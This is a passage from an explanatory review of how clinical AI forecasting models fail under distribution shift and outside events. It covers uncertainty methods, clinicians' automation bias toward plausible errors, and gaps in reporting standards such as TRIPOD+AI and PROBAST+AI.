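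The closest test of a shared shock uses business records, not patients. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines forecasts made before and after COVID-19 disrupted companies. Coverage was mostly close to the 90% target on validation data but ranged from 12% to 100% afterwards. A method that keeps adjusting to new outcomes restored average coverage, but its prediction sets became much less informative, as in the example of the hospital stay.

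In other cases, the stated uncertainty does warn of errors. Hariharan and colleagues trained five versions of their Alzheimer's model on different random samples of patients and used the disagreement between them as a measure of the model's uncertainty. On a separate cohort, the disagreement rose along with the errors. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* reports a similar result for 789 lymphoma samples whose gene measurements differed from the training data. The original model misclassified 129 of them, and the conformal version flagged 112 of those as uncertain. In both studies, the inputs at least partly showed how the new patients differed from those in the training data.

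### Flagging unfamiliar patients

Before a model makes a forecast, a detector of unusual inputs checks whether the patient resembles those in the training data. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, has one built in. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data are too unlike both sets, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

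Across more than six million forecasts, COMPOSER labelled as indeterminate about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and about 8% of those for patients with it. In intensive care at a second hospital, it produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The two networks differ in other ways, so the detector may not account for the whole difference.

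*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that using COMPOSER in two emergency departments was associated with a 17% relative fall in in-hospital sepsis deaths. That result covers the whole alert system and does not isolate the detector's effect.

COMPOSER's test on later patients ended in February 2020, just before sepsis alerts surged at other US hospitals. A detector might have flagged many patients with COVID-19 as unfamiliar, or it might have accepted them because their fever and failing lungs closely matched the stored examples of sepsis.

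Missing data pose a similar problem, because a record with too many gaps could produce a falsely reassuring score. Shashikumar and colleagues designed COMPOSER to catch such records. A flag like this would have been useful at the Pennsylvania cancer clinics, but blood tests were often missing there even before the pandemic, so a detector trained on those records might have treated the gap as normal.

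Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low-risk one. They suggest recommending further tests in some cases, and tracking the weekly share of indeterminate results to detect when the model needs updating.

General measures of a model's uncertainty are not a dependable substitute for a detector built to flag unusual patients. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a wide range of these measures on health records and found that the measures did not reliably identify such patients.

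### Declining to answer

In abstention, also called selective prediction, a model gives no forecast when its uncertainty is above a threshold and leaves the case to a clinician. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend abstention as an option for healthcare AI and conformal prediction as a basis for deciding when to abstain. Abstaining should make the remaining forecasts more accurate if the uncertain forecasts are the most likely to be wrong.

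Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that letting a model abstain when it is uncertain often fails to improve its remaining answers. They tested models that identify 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The main model had an AUROC of 0.739 when it answered every case. When it could abstain, its AUROC averaged 0.705 across a range of abstention thresholds, which means the remaining answers were worse. The effect varied widely between conditions. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised that average to 0.764, but the researchers do not consider the problem solved.

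The use of entropy to measure uncertainty helps explain the failure. Entropy is highest when the possible answers are equally likely and zero when one is certain. For a yes-or-no outcome, a predicted risk of 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a risk of 3% has 0.19. A model that abstains when entropy is high will give no forecast for the patient with a 40% risk but will give one for the patient with a 3% risk. If the second patient then has a serious fall, the miss counts as a confident error, even though the 3% may have been perfectly calibrated and the low entropy meant only that a fall was unlikely.

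Running a model several times may not reveal its errors. In Monte Carlo dropout, the program repeats a forecast with different parts of the neural network switched off at random and uses how much the results vary as a measure of uncertainty. *SECURE-AI* (2026) applies this to a model that analyses recordings of coughs. The model was wrong in the same way on every run, so uncertainty was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Keeping only the most confident half of the answers reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points on one dataset.

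Abstention also tends to get worse as patients or equipment change. In tests on images, including cancer slides from a different hospital system, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) finds that abstention separates easy cases from hard ones less well as the shift grows, and that the models become confident in wrong predictions.

A forecast's stated uncertainty can be a useful warning when the recent data contain signs of a change. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) shows a patient whose glucose forecasts had wider uncertainty bands at turning points. The bands included dangerously low levels that the central forecast missed, so a doctor could use the lower edge as an alarm. A different model, using Monte Carlo dropout on the same patient and inputs, often had bands too narrow to contain the real values.

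An uncertain result can also prompt a search for more information. The newer San Diego system uses a language model to assess 19 possible conditions when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain range. These conditions include COVID-19, which a list made in 2019 could not have included.

### Patients who look ordinary beforehand

All these methods calculate a warning from the patient's record. Suppose two patients have identical records on Monday, and one slips on a wet floor on Tuesday. On Monday, both have the same forecast, interval and detector result. A model that abstains for the patient who will fall must also abstain for the other.

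Among 1,000 patients who each have a 3% risk of a serious fall, declining to forecast for 100 would remove three of the 30 misses on average. Removing all 30 would mean making no forecasts. Abstaining for frailer patients removes more misses per forecast withheld, but in Bradford, a model that abstained for everyone with severe frailty would still have withheld about nine forecasts for each miss it avoided. Telling doctors that these patients have a 10% risk of a serious fall would be more useful than giving no forecast.

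Records can look just as ordinary before a shared shock. In December 2019, nothing in a typical American patient's history would have marked their forecast for the following spring as unusually uncertain. Once people arrived at hospital with COVID-19, a detector could use their new symptoms and test results, but by then the earlier forecasts had failed. During the blood culture shortage in Virginia, a detector that checked one patient at a time would probably have found nothing unusual.

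When an accident happens at a known rate, a forecast can state that rate. For example, it could give the expected course of a patient's kidney disease and, separately, a 3% chance of a serious fall. A program that simulates a patient's possible futures can estimate this chance by counting the futures that include a fall, as Comet does, instead of averaging the futures. However, 30 futures are too few to estimate a risk this small.

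## How clinicians respond to errors that look plausible

A patient's record often gives no sign that a forecast is about to fail, so the clinician reading the forecast has to catch the error. In the opinion piece *AI's Invisible Error*, the blogger samashoo argues that plausible errors are harder to catch than absurd ones. Any doctor would doubt a potassium reading of 12 in a patient without symptoms, but few would doubt a forecast of kidney decline in someone who already has kidney disease.

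No experiment seems to have compared how clinicians respond to plausible and absurd versions of the same wrong advice. Clinicians often follow wrong advice in experiments, but in one simulation they stopped most of the extreme errors. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much plausibility matters.

### Wrong advice on diagnosis

In 2023 a team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan published the best-known of these experiments in the medical journal JAMA. The team gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Clinicians judged two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions. The team had deliberately biased the model in three of those six.

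*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar test in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten AI ratings shown were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they chose. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

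| Participants | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians | No AI | 73% | 62% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Correct advice | 82% | 46% |
| 44 doctors using ChatGPT | Correct advice in all six cases | 85% | 73% |

Only the first row shows how much worse clinicians did than they would have done alone. In the other rows, part of the gap comes from losing good advice. The last row may also understate the effect of the errors, because it seems to average all six cases, including three without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted difference of 14 points implies a gap of about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect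 on those who did was probably larger still.

In an experiment cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), incorrect prompts from detection software made some readers of medical images miss cancers they had found unaided in the same images. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

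### Extreme doses and fluent drafts

The best evidence on obvious errors comes from a mock intensive care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 physicians to treat six simulated patients with sepsis. The physicians examined a mannequin and its charts, chose doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug, and then saw doses that they believed an AI had recommended. Two of the six recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses. For each recommendation, the researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out.

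In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63), or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones (about 44), so about two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe. Some of these decisions may have been honest disagreements with the labels, since doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels rather than all of them.

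Festor and colleagues warn that using such extreme doses may overstate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice. The physicians had also committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of them. Those physicians looked longer at the AI screen after unsafe advice, but not longer at its explanations or the patient's chart. The physicians seem to have caught the errors mainly by comparing the AI's dose with their own.

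Doctors did much worse with errors in fluent text. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to correct it adequately, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one faulty reply.

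Physicians let through about 17% of the extreme doses but roughly 65% to 75% of the errors in the drafts. This fits the idea that plausible errors are harder to catch. But the physicians in London were judging one number at a time in a critical situation, while those editing messages were doing routine paperwork and may have paid less attention to any kind of error.

Other researchers have also tested errors at only one level of plausibility. EndoAI (2026) describes a trial with 111 medical students in which the misleading explanations were all plausible and often built on accurate premises. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, experts instead excluded any faulty explanation that matched a plausible but rare case. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, did vary how intuitive the advice was, which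 affected how credible participants found it. But it measured belief in the advice, not whether clinicians caught errors.

Researchers could test without much difficulty whether physicians miss more diagnoses when an AI's error is plausible than when it is absurd. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 11 of 22 physicians saw an AI's ten most likely diagnoses for each of 16 cases, and the list left out the correct diagnosis in half of them. In those cases, researchers could randomly fill one place on the list with either a plausible wrong diagnosis or an absurd one. If the rest of the list stayed the same, any difference in what physicians missed would come from plausibility.

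### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

A plausible error is often one that a doctor could make without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* gives a rare estimate of how often this happens. Physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9% of cases when they saw its suggestion, and in 40.4% when they did not. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). If we take these rates at face value, about 70% of the agreement with wrong advice (40.4/56.9) would have happened without the AI.

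This makes agreement a poor measure of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence is better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a stricter measure. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the total includes cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher.

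Counting how often clinicians change their minds misses the harm done when an AI reinforces a mistake they have already made. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes this "false confirmation" in pathology, where an AI repeats an expert's own mistaken estimate and so gives the expert less reason to look again. Plausible errors should be especially likely to have this effect, because a doctor may already believe them.

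There is also evidence that clinicians do not simply follow AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, reports that participants agreed with wrong advice less often than with correct advice, and often felt less confident after seeing it. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not insert errors, so it does not show whether physicians would catch a mistake.

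### Explanations, ratings and withheld predictions

In the JAMA study, half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw explanations and by 11.3 points among those who did not. That difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit (the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points). University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The diagnoses were ordinary for a breathless patient, and seeing irrelevant reasons did little to make clinicians doubt them.

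Written reasoning may work better than a list of possible diagnoses. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats of AI output with radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. The list made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. This is a concern for forecasts like those from Risk Horizons, which are ranked lists without reasons.

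An AI's reasoning can also mislead readers who lack the knowledge to check it. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which experts used an AI's explanation to test their own opinion, while non-experts used it to form one. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. The physicians in London chose a dose before seeing the AI's, which may be another reason they did well.

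A warning about a particular answer can improve decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and inserted errors into the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each answer. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the warnings changed their work and not just their stated trust. The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure.

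The traffic light would probably not warn clinicians about an error caused by an external event, because its colour came from the average rating of three other language models. Given the history of a patient with kidney disease, all three would presumably rate a forecast of kidney decline as sound, and the light would be green.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how abstention affects the decisions of 259 clinicians, using respiratory failure cases like those in the JAMA study. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm that the message implied nothing about whether the patient had the condition.

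| Conditions for which the AI was likely to be wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians thought more readily of the conditions still displayed. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 points among the rest, but these groups also differed in age and profession.

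This was close to a best case for the technique, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and no real system could identify every wrong prediction. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the decline, though it would not easily explain why unneeded treatments returned to normal.

No published trial seems to have tested whether showing clinicians a prediction interval changes what they do.

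### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

The tasks discussed so far are diagnosis, treatment and correspondence, where clinicians can usually find evidence of an error in an X-ray, a chart or the patient's message. When they read a forecast for next year, they can check only whether it fits the record. A plausible error fits the record by definition, so careful reading will not reveal it.

People may also defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The task was annotation rather than clinical work, but the result suggests that a forecast, which no amount of effort can confirm, might get even less scrutiny.

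Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the most relevant experiment on forecasts. Engineers there asked 450 nursing students and 12 nurses to rate their concern for patients they were monitoring remotely. Some participants saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an imminent emergency. Accurate estimates improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. If performance means how much more concern participants showed for patients heading for an emergency than for stable ones, a fall of more than 100% means they were more concerned about the stable patients.

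This result suggests that people don't always notice large errors. Participants performed worst when the estimate was most wrong, even though they could see vital signs and test results, and even when annotations of those data did not support the estimate. But a very wrong estimate can look plausible, and a student may find a 5% risk reasonable for a patient who is about to collapse. Almost all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might have been more willing to reject the estimates.

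Clinicians may not discover the error later either. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI falsely label certain patients as likely to respond well to a drug, then treated patients and observed the results. In the first experiment, most gave more doses to the patients with that label and judged the drug more effective for them. In the second, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians did not realise this. Similarly, a forecast of kidney decline could seem correct if it leads a doctor to order more kidney tests and so find more abnormal results.

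### When the forecast leaves out a fall

Plausible errors are arguably safer than absurd ones. A doctor who acted on the forecast of worsening kidney and heart disease for Qu and Färber's patient might have repeated a blood test or reviewed the patient's drugs. Either would have been sensible care whether or not the patient later fell. An absurd forecast, such as a pregnancy in an elderly man, would prompt no useful care and might lead the doctor to ignore the next forecast, which could be right.

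The argument is strongest when the chronic risk is real and the action imposes little burden. It is weaker when a plausible error leads to treatment, as when sepsis alerts prompt antibiotics and fluids for patients with a virus. For the patient with kidney disease, a stronger dose of a blood pressure drug could cause dizziness and make a fall more likely. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to ask what kinds of errors a model makes and which patients are harmed by them, because a false alarm and a missed case rarely do equal harm.

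Omissions from the list are the bigger risk. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, observes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Leaving falls off the list does harm only if the doctor would otherwise have asked about them, but a sensible-looking list of kidney and heart problems takes up the time or attention that would have gone to that question.

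Suppose 1,000 similar patients each have a 10% risk of a serious fall and a 20% risk of kidney decline. With the list, doctors check the kidneys of 100 more patients but ask 100 fewer about falls. If a kidney check prevents one in ten declines and a conversation about falls prevents one in five falls, the list prevents two cases of kidney decline (100 × 0.2 × 0.1) and causes two falls (100 × 0.1 × 0.2). As in this invented example, a list can be reasonable for every patient and still do no good overall. If the patients' risk of falling then doubled, the same list would cause four falls.

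Nobody seems to have measured whether forecasts displace other questions in this way. The closest evidence is from a study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which missed treatments rose from 31% to 42% when the model withheld its prediction for one condition but displayed others. Those clinicians were told explicitly that something was missing, whereas a list of ten likely events that omits falls gives no sign that a fall was possible.

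An absurd item on the list might reduce this risk, because a doctor who distrusts the list would probably keep asking about falls. But that doctor might also ignore a correct forecast of kidney decline. Whether ignoring the forecast does more harm than not asking about falls depends on how often the model is right about the kidneys and how often asking about falls prevents one. A doctor looking at the list has neither figure.

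## What research papers are asked to report

A doctor should be able to learn from a research paper how often its model is right about kidney decline. Several groups of researchers have published checklists of what such papers should contain, including where the data came from and which patients were left out. But authors can complete the main checklists for prediction studies without showing how their model fails when an outside event intervenes.

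### Four standards and whom they bind

TRIPOD+AI is the main checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues published it in the BMJ in 2024, in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, to replace a version from 2015. It has 27 items, divided into 52 parts. The team chose the items through two rounds of surveys, with 170 and 200 respondents, and an online meeting in July 2022.

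That process did not cover large language models, which can give different answers to the same question (*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, 2026). Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues therefore wrote an extension, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (2025), with 19 items divided into 50 parts. Some parts apply only to certain tasks, such as forecasting patient outcomes. The group plans to update the guideline regularly.

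*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a study, not for writing one. It has 16 questions about how a team built a model and 18 about how it tested the model. An assessor uses the answers about testing to rate the risk of bias, meaning a systematic gap between reported and true performance, as low, high or unclear. The assessor also rates applicability, which is how well the study fits the assessor's intended use.

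The DECIDE-AI checklist covers the first small studies of a system in live clinical use, including its safety and how staff use it. Vasey and colleagues published it in May 2022 with input from 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (2025), has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Authors are asked to describe, for example, the system's intended users and "its planned integration in the care pathway". Randomised trials have a separate checklist, CONSORT-AI, which includes an analysis of error cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026).

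Authors have to follow these standards only if a journal, funder or university requires it. Collins and colleagues urge journals to demand a completed checklist that gives the page where each item appears. Gallifant and colleagues report that many journals already mention TRIPOD in their instructions to authors.

### What the items cover

The table compares the two reporting checklists on the subjects that matter most for outside events.

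| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | "Specify the dates of the collected participant data" | "the date of the oldest and newest item of text" |
| Participants | "Describe the eligibility criteria for study participants" | Number of patients with and without the outcome, in studies that evaluate a model on patient records |
| Missing data | "Describe how missing data were handled" | The same, plus imbalanced data |
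| Performance | Estimates "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups" | Results on metrics chosen in advance, or from human evaluation |
| Limitations | "Discuss any limitations of the study" | The same words |

The dates are probably the most useful item here. If the training and test records both run from 2012 to 2025, a reader can see that both include the pandemic. TRIPOD+AI also has an item on differences between the two datasets, such as a different type of hospital or definition of the outcome.

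TRIPOD-LLM asks researchers to report the date of the newest text used to train a language model and the last date of training. The dates of the patient records alone don't show whether the model was trained on text about later events. Suppose researchers give a model records that end in December 2019 and have it forecast 2020. If its general training included text from 2023, it has already learned about COVID-19, so the test doesn't measure how well it forecasts without knowledge of the pandemic.

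The missing-data items might not have revealed the problem at the Pennsylvania cancer clinics, where the share of appointments without a recent blood test rose during the pandemic. TRIPOD+AI requires papers to report the amount of missing data for each data source, but not for each period. A paper could meet the standard with a single average for 2019 and 2020, which would hide the rise.

The TRIPOD+AI items on uncertainty concern the model's average performance, not the forecast for one patient. A paper that reports an AUROC of 0.82 with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.84 satisfies them, even if each patient's forecast is a single number with no range.

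Change over time gets less attention than differences between hospitals. TRIPOD+AI has an item on uneven performance across hospitals or countries, but it begins "If examined", so a team that never checked has nothing to report. TRIPOD+AI has no equivalent item for uneven performance across months or years.

### Four things that no item requires

In this table, "required" means that a standard's main checklist contains the item or question. The entries do not cover the longer guidance that comes with each standard. DECIDE-AI is not included because it covers live use, a later stage than the forecasting studies discussed here.

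| | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the data | Required | Required | Absent |
| Handling of missing data | Required | Required | Required |
| Types of error | Absent | Required for some tasks, but not for forecasting outcomes | Absent |
| Temporal split | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Separate results for novel events | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Count of external events among the failures | Absent | Absent | Absent |
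| How the authors chose their examples of errors | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The last four are not even recommendations. There is a good reason not to recommend the temporal split, at least in the reporting checklists. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". It is meant to make authors describe what they did, and a random split can be the right choice for some purposes.

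That reason does not excuse the other three gaps. Authors can report how they chose an example of an error and how many failures followed an accident. Explaining the choice would take one sentence. TRIPOD-LLM has an item on the presence and type of errors, but it applies to tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Errors in forecasts can be just as varied, so leaving forecasts out is hard to justify.

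PROBAST+AI is used to judge methods, so a question about temporal splits would fit there. Its closest question is whether a team avoided data leakage, which happens when information from the training data gets into the test data. A team can satisfy that question by keeping each patient in either the training set or the test set, even if the patients in both sets lived through the same pandemic.

The tool can also be lenient about tests on a single dataset. If researchers tested a model only on held-out patients from the dataset they built it on, an assessor might first rate the analysis as having a high risk of bias. Moons and colleagues allow the assessor to change the overall rating to low if the dataset was large and the rest of the study raises no concerns. This makes sense for judging how the model performs for similar patients in the same years. A hospital that wants forecasts for next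 year could record a concern about applicability, but only if the assessor thinks to do so.

### What a compliant paper on Comet would leave out

Comet, Epic's simulator of patient futures, does not clearly fall under either the TRIPOD+AI or the TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist. TRIPOD+AI is mainly for non-generative models and TRIPOD-LLM is for language models, but Comet generates medical events rather than text. Most TRIPOD+AI items still fit, and the paper by Waxler and colleagues already covers many of them.

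| Subject | What Waxler and colleagues report | What a clinician still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and data split | Records from 1 January 2012 to 17 April 2025, with patients assigned at random | How well the model forecasts a year that is missing from its training data |
| Participants | Adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years | How well it works for people who rarely see a doctor |
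| Missing data | Care at health systems outside the database is absent, and time tokens mark the gaps | Whether the model mistakes missed care for good health |
| Performance | Results on 78 tasks | How many of the new diagnoses at a visit it predicts, and how well it predicts injuries |
| Limitations | Errors in records, loss of detail in test results, no results for subgroups | How many of its misses followed an outside event |

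To comply fully with TRIPOD+AI, the researchers would need to add results for key groups of patients, which they leave to future work. These results would be valuable, but they would fill at most one gap in the right-hand column, the one about people who rarely see a doctor.

The paper also shows why reporting is worthwhile. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that sorting laboratory results into deciles can blur rare but important extremes. A doctor can infer from this that the model may not distinguish a slightly raised result from a life-threatening one, which nobody could learn from an AUROC.

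Where a disclosure appears also matters. The remark that temporal splits are a task for future work is in the methods, under data preparation, rather than in the limitations section, where a busy reader would look for it. The title of the paper's "Plausibility statistics" section could also mislead readers, because the section covers whether the simulated futures were realistic on average, but not whether the wrong forecasts for individuals made clinical sense.

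Under PROBAST+AI, Comet's test counts as internal validation because the training and test patients came from the same dataset. Given the 118 million patients, an assessor could rate the test's risk of bias as low if the other parts of the assessment raised no concerns. That rating would not show how accurate Comet's forecasts would be in the next pandemic.

### How well papers follow the standards

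There seem to be few large audits so far of how completely papers follow TRIPOD+AI. A standard system for scoring this, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), appeared online only in December 2025. Recent audits of the newer standards are small, and most cover systems that do not forecast patient outcomes.

*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) covers eight studies of chatbots. Only one (13%) cited the TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist. Five (63%) gave their prompts only in part, and three (38%) did not report them. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied the same checklist in a review of 23 studies on kidney care. Most authors described their aims and the background adequately, but they often gave incomplete information about their data and seldom shared their code.

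Ratings of bias are also poor. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (2026) used PROBAST+AI to rate seven studies and found a high risk of bias in five (71%) and an unclear risk in two. It also found concerns about applicability in six.

Poor reporting can make it impossible to tell whether a study was biased. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the 2019 version of PROBAST instead of a full assessment with the newer PROBAST+AI. Many of the studies it reviewed predated PROBAST+AI and lacked the details the new tool needs, so the result would have been "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". A study rated "unclear" may therefore be sound but poorly reported.

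Some fields have few studies to appraise with DECIDE-AI. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025) used it to appraise the literature but found only six eligible studies among 5,987 search results.

The best recent figures on testing over time come from a review that used none of these checklists. Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues (2025), in *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, tabulated 18 studies of disease risk models and listed the kind of shift each one tested. By their labels, seven (39%) tested a model across time. They had searched for studies that tested models in a new period or place, so the share among all published models is probably lower. Most of the reports also gave no measure of how many alerts staff would receive, and the number of alerts was the problem nurses noticed at Michigan.

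### Three failure modes that a 2026 review wants reported

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, reviewed 119 studies of models that forecast the course of a disease. They name three recurring failures that "deserve explicit reporting":

- **Semantic overreach** is reading a forecast as the effect of a treatment. If patients on a drug die more often because doctors give it to the sickest, a model may forecast more deaths with the drug, but stopping it would not save anyone.
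- **Transport fragility** is a loss of performance when coding habits or care differ between institutions.
- **Uncertainty under-specification** is giving a single forecast for a patient unlike those in the data, without any warning.

These would be useful additions to a paper. The Virginia blood culture shortage resembles the second problem, though the change came over time at one health system. A new virus can produce the third. But an ordinary accident fits none of the three categories. A patient with a calibrated 3% risk of a fall may still fall, even when there is no confusion of cause and effect, no move to a new hospital and no hidden uncertainty.

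Feng and colleagues also want authors to report performance at each time when a doctor might make a decision, instead of one pooled AUROC. Their formula is:

AUC(t, h) = P(risk of patient i > risk of patient j, given that i has the event between t and t + h and j has it only after t + h)

Here t is the time of the decision and h is how far ahead the model forecasts. For example, researchers could calculate the one-year AUROC at diagnosis and again six and twelve months after it. If it fell from 0.85 to 0.65, the pooled figure would not show that the model predicts less well later in the illness.

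But in this example, t is the time since the patient's diagnosis, not a calendar date. The calculation would combine patients who reached six months in 2019 with those who reached it in April 2020, and averaging could hide the effect of the first wave of COVID-19. To detect an outside event, researchers would need to repeat the calculation for each calendar month. They would also need to measure calibration, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and that ranking barely changes when everyone's risk doubles. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting both.

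### Honest and reassuring failure analyses

Many papers include a few examples of errors with an explanation for each. These examples can be reassuring but uninformative. Suppose a model misses 10,000 diagnoses and only 100 of them (1%) follow an accident. The authors could still pick two of those 100 and truthfully describe them as impossible to foresee.

An honest analysis chooses failures by a rule fixed before anyone reads the cases. The simplest rule is to sample randomly from all misses and state their total number. If 10 misses in a random sample of 100 followed an accident, the true share is probably between about 6% and 17%. Two hand-picked patients, like those in Qu and Färber's paper, can't be used to estimate this share. Researchers who care most about severe errors could sample only those, if they define "severe" first. The study protocol would be a good place to record the rule,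 because TRIPOD+AI already has an item on where to find the protocol.

Clinicians should judge the plausibility of errors blind, as in the experiment proposed for Risk Horizons. Parts of the existing checklists could serve as a model. TRIPOD+AI calls for papers to report any steps taken to blind the assessment of outcomes, and TRIPOD-LLM calls for the assessors' qualifications and how often they agreed. Neither checklist specifically applies these rules to explanations of errors.

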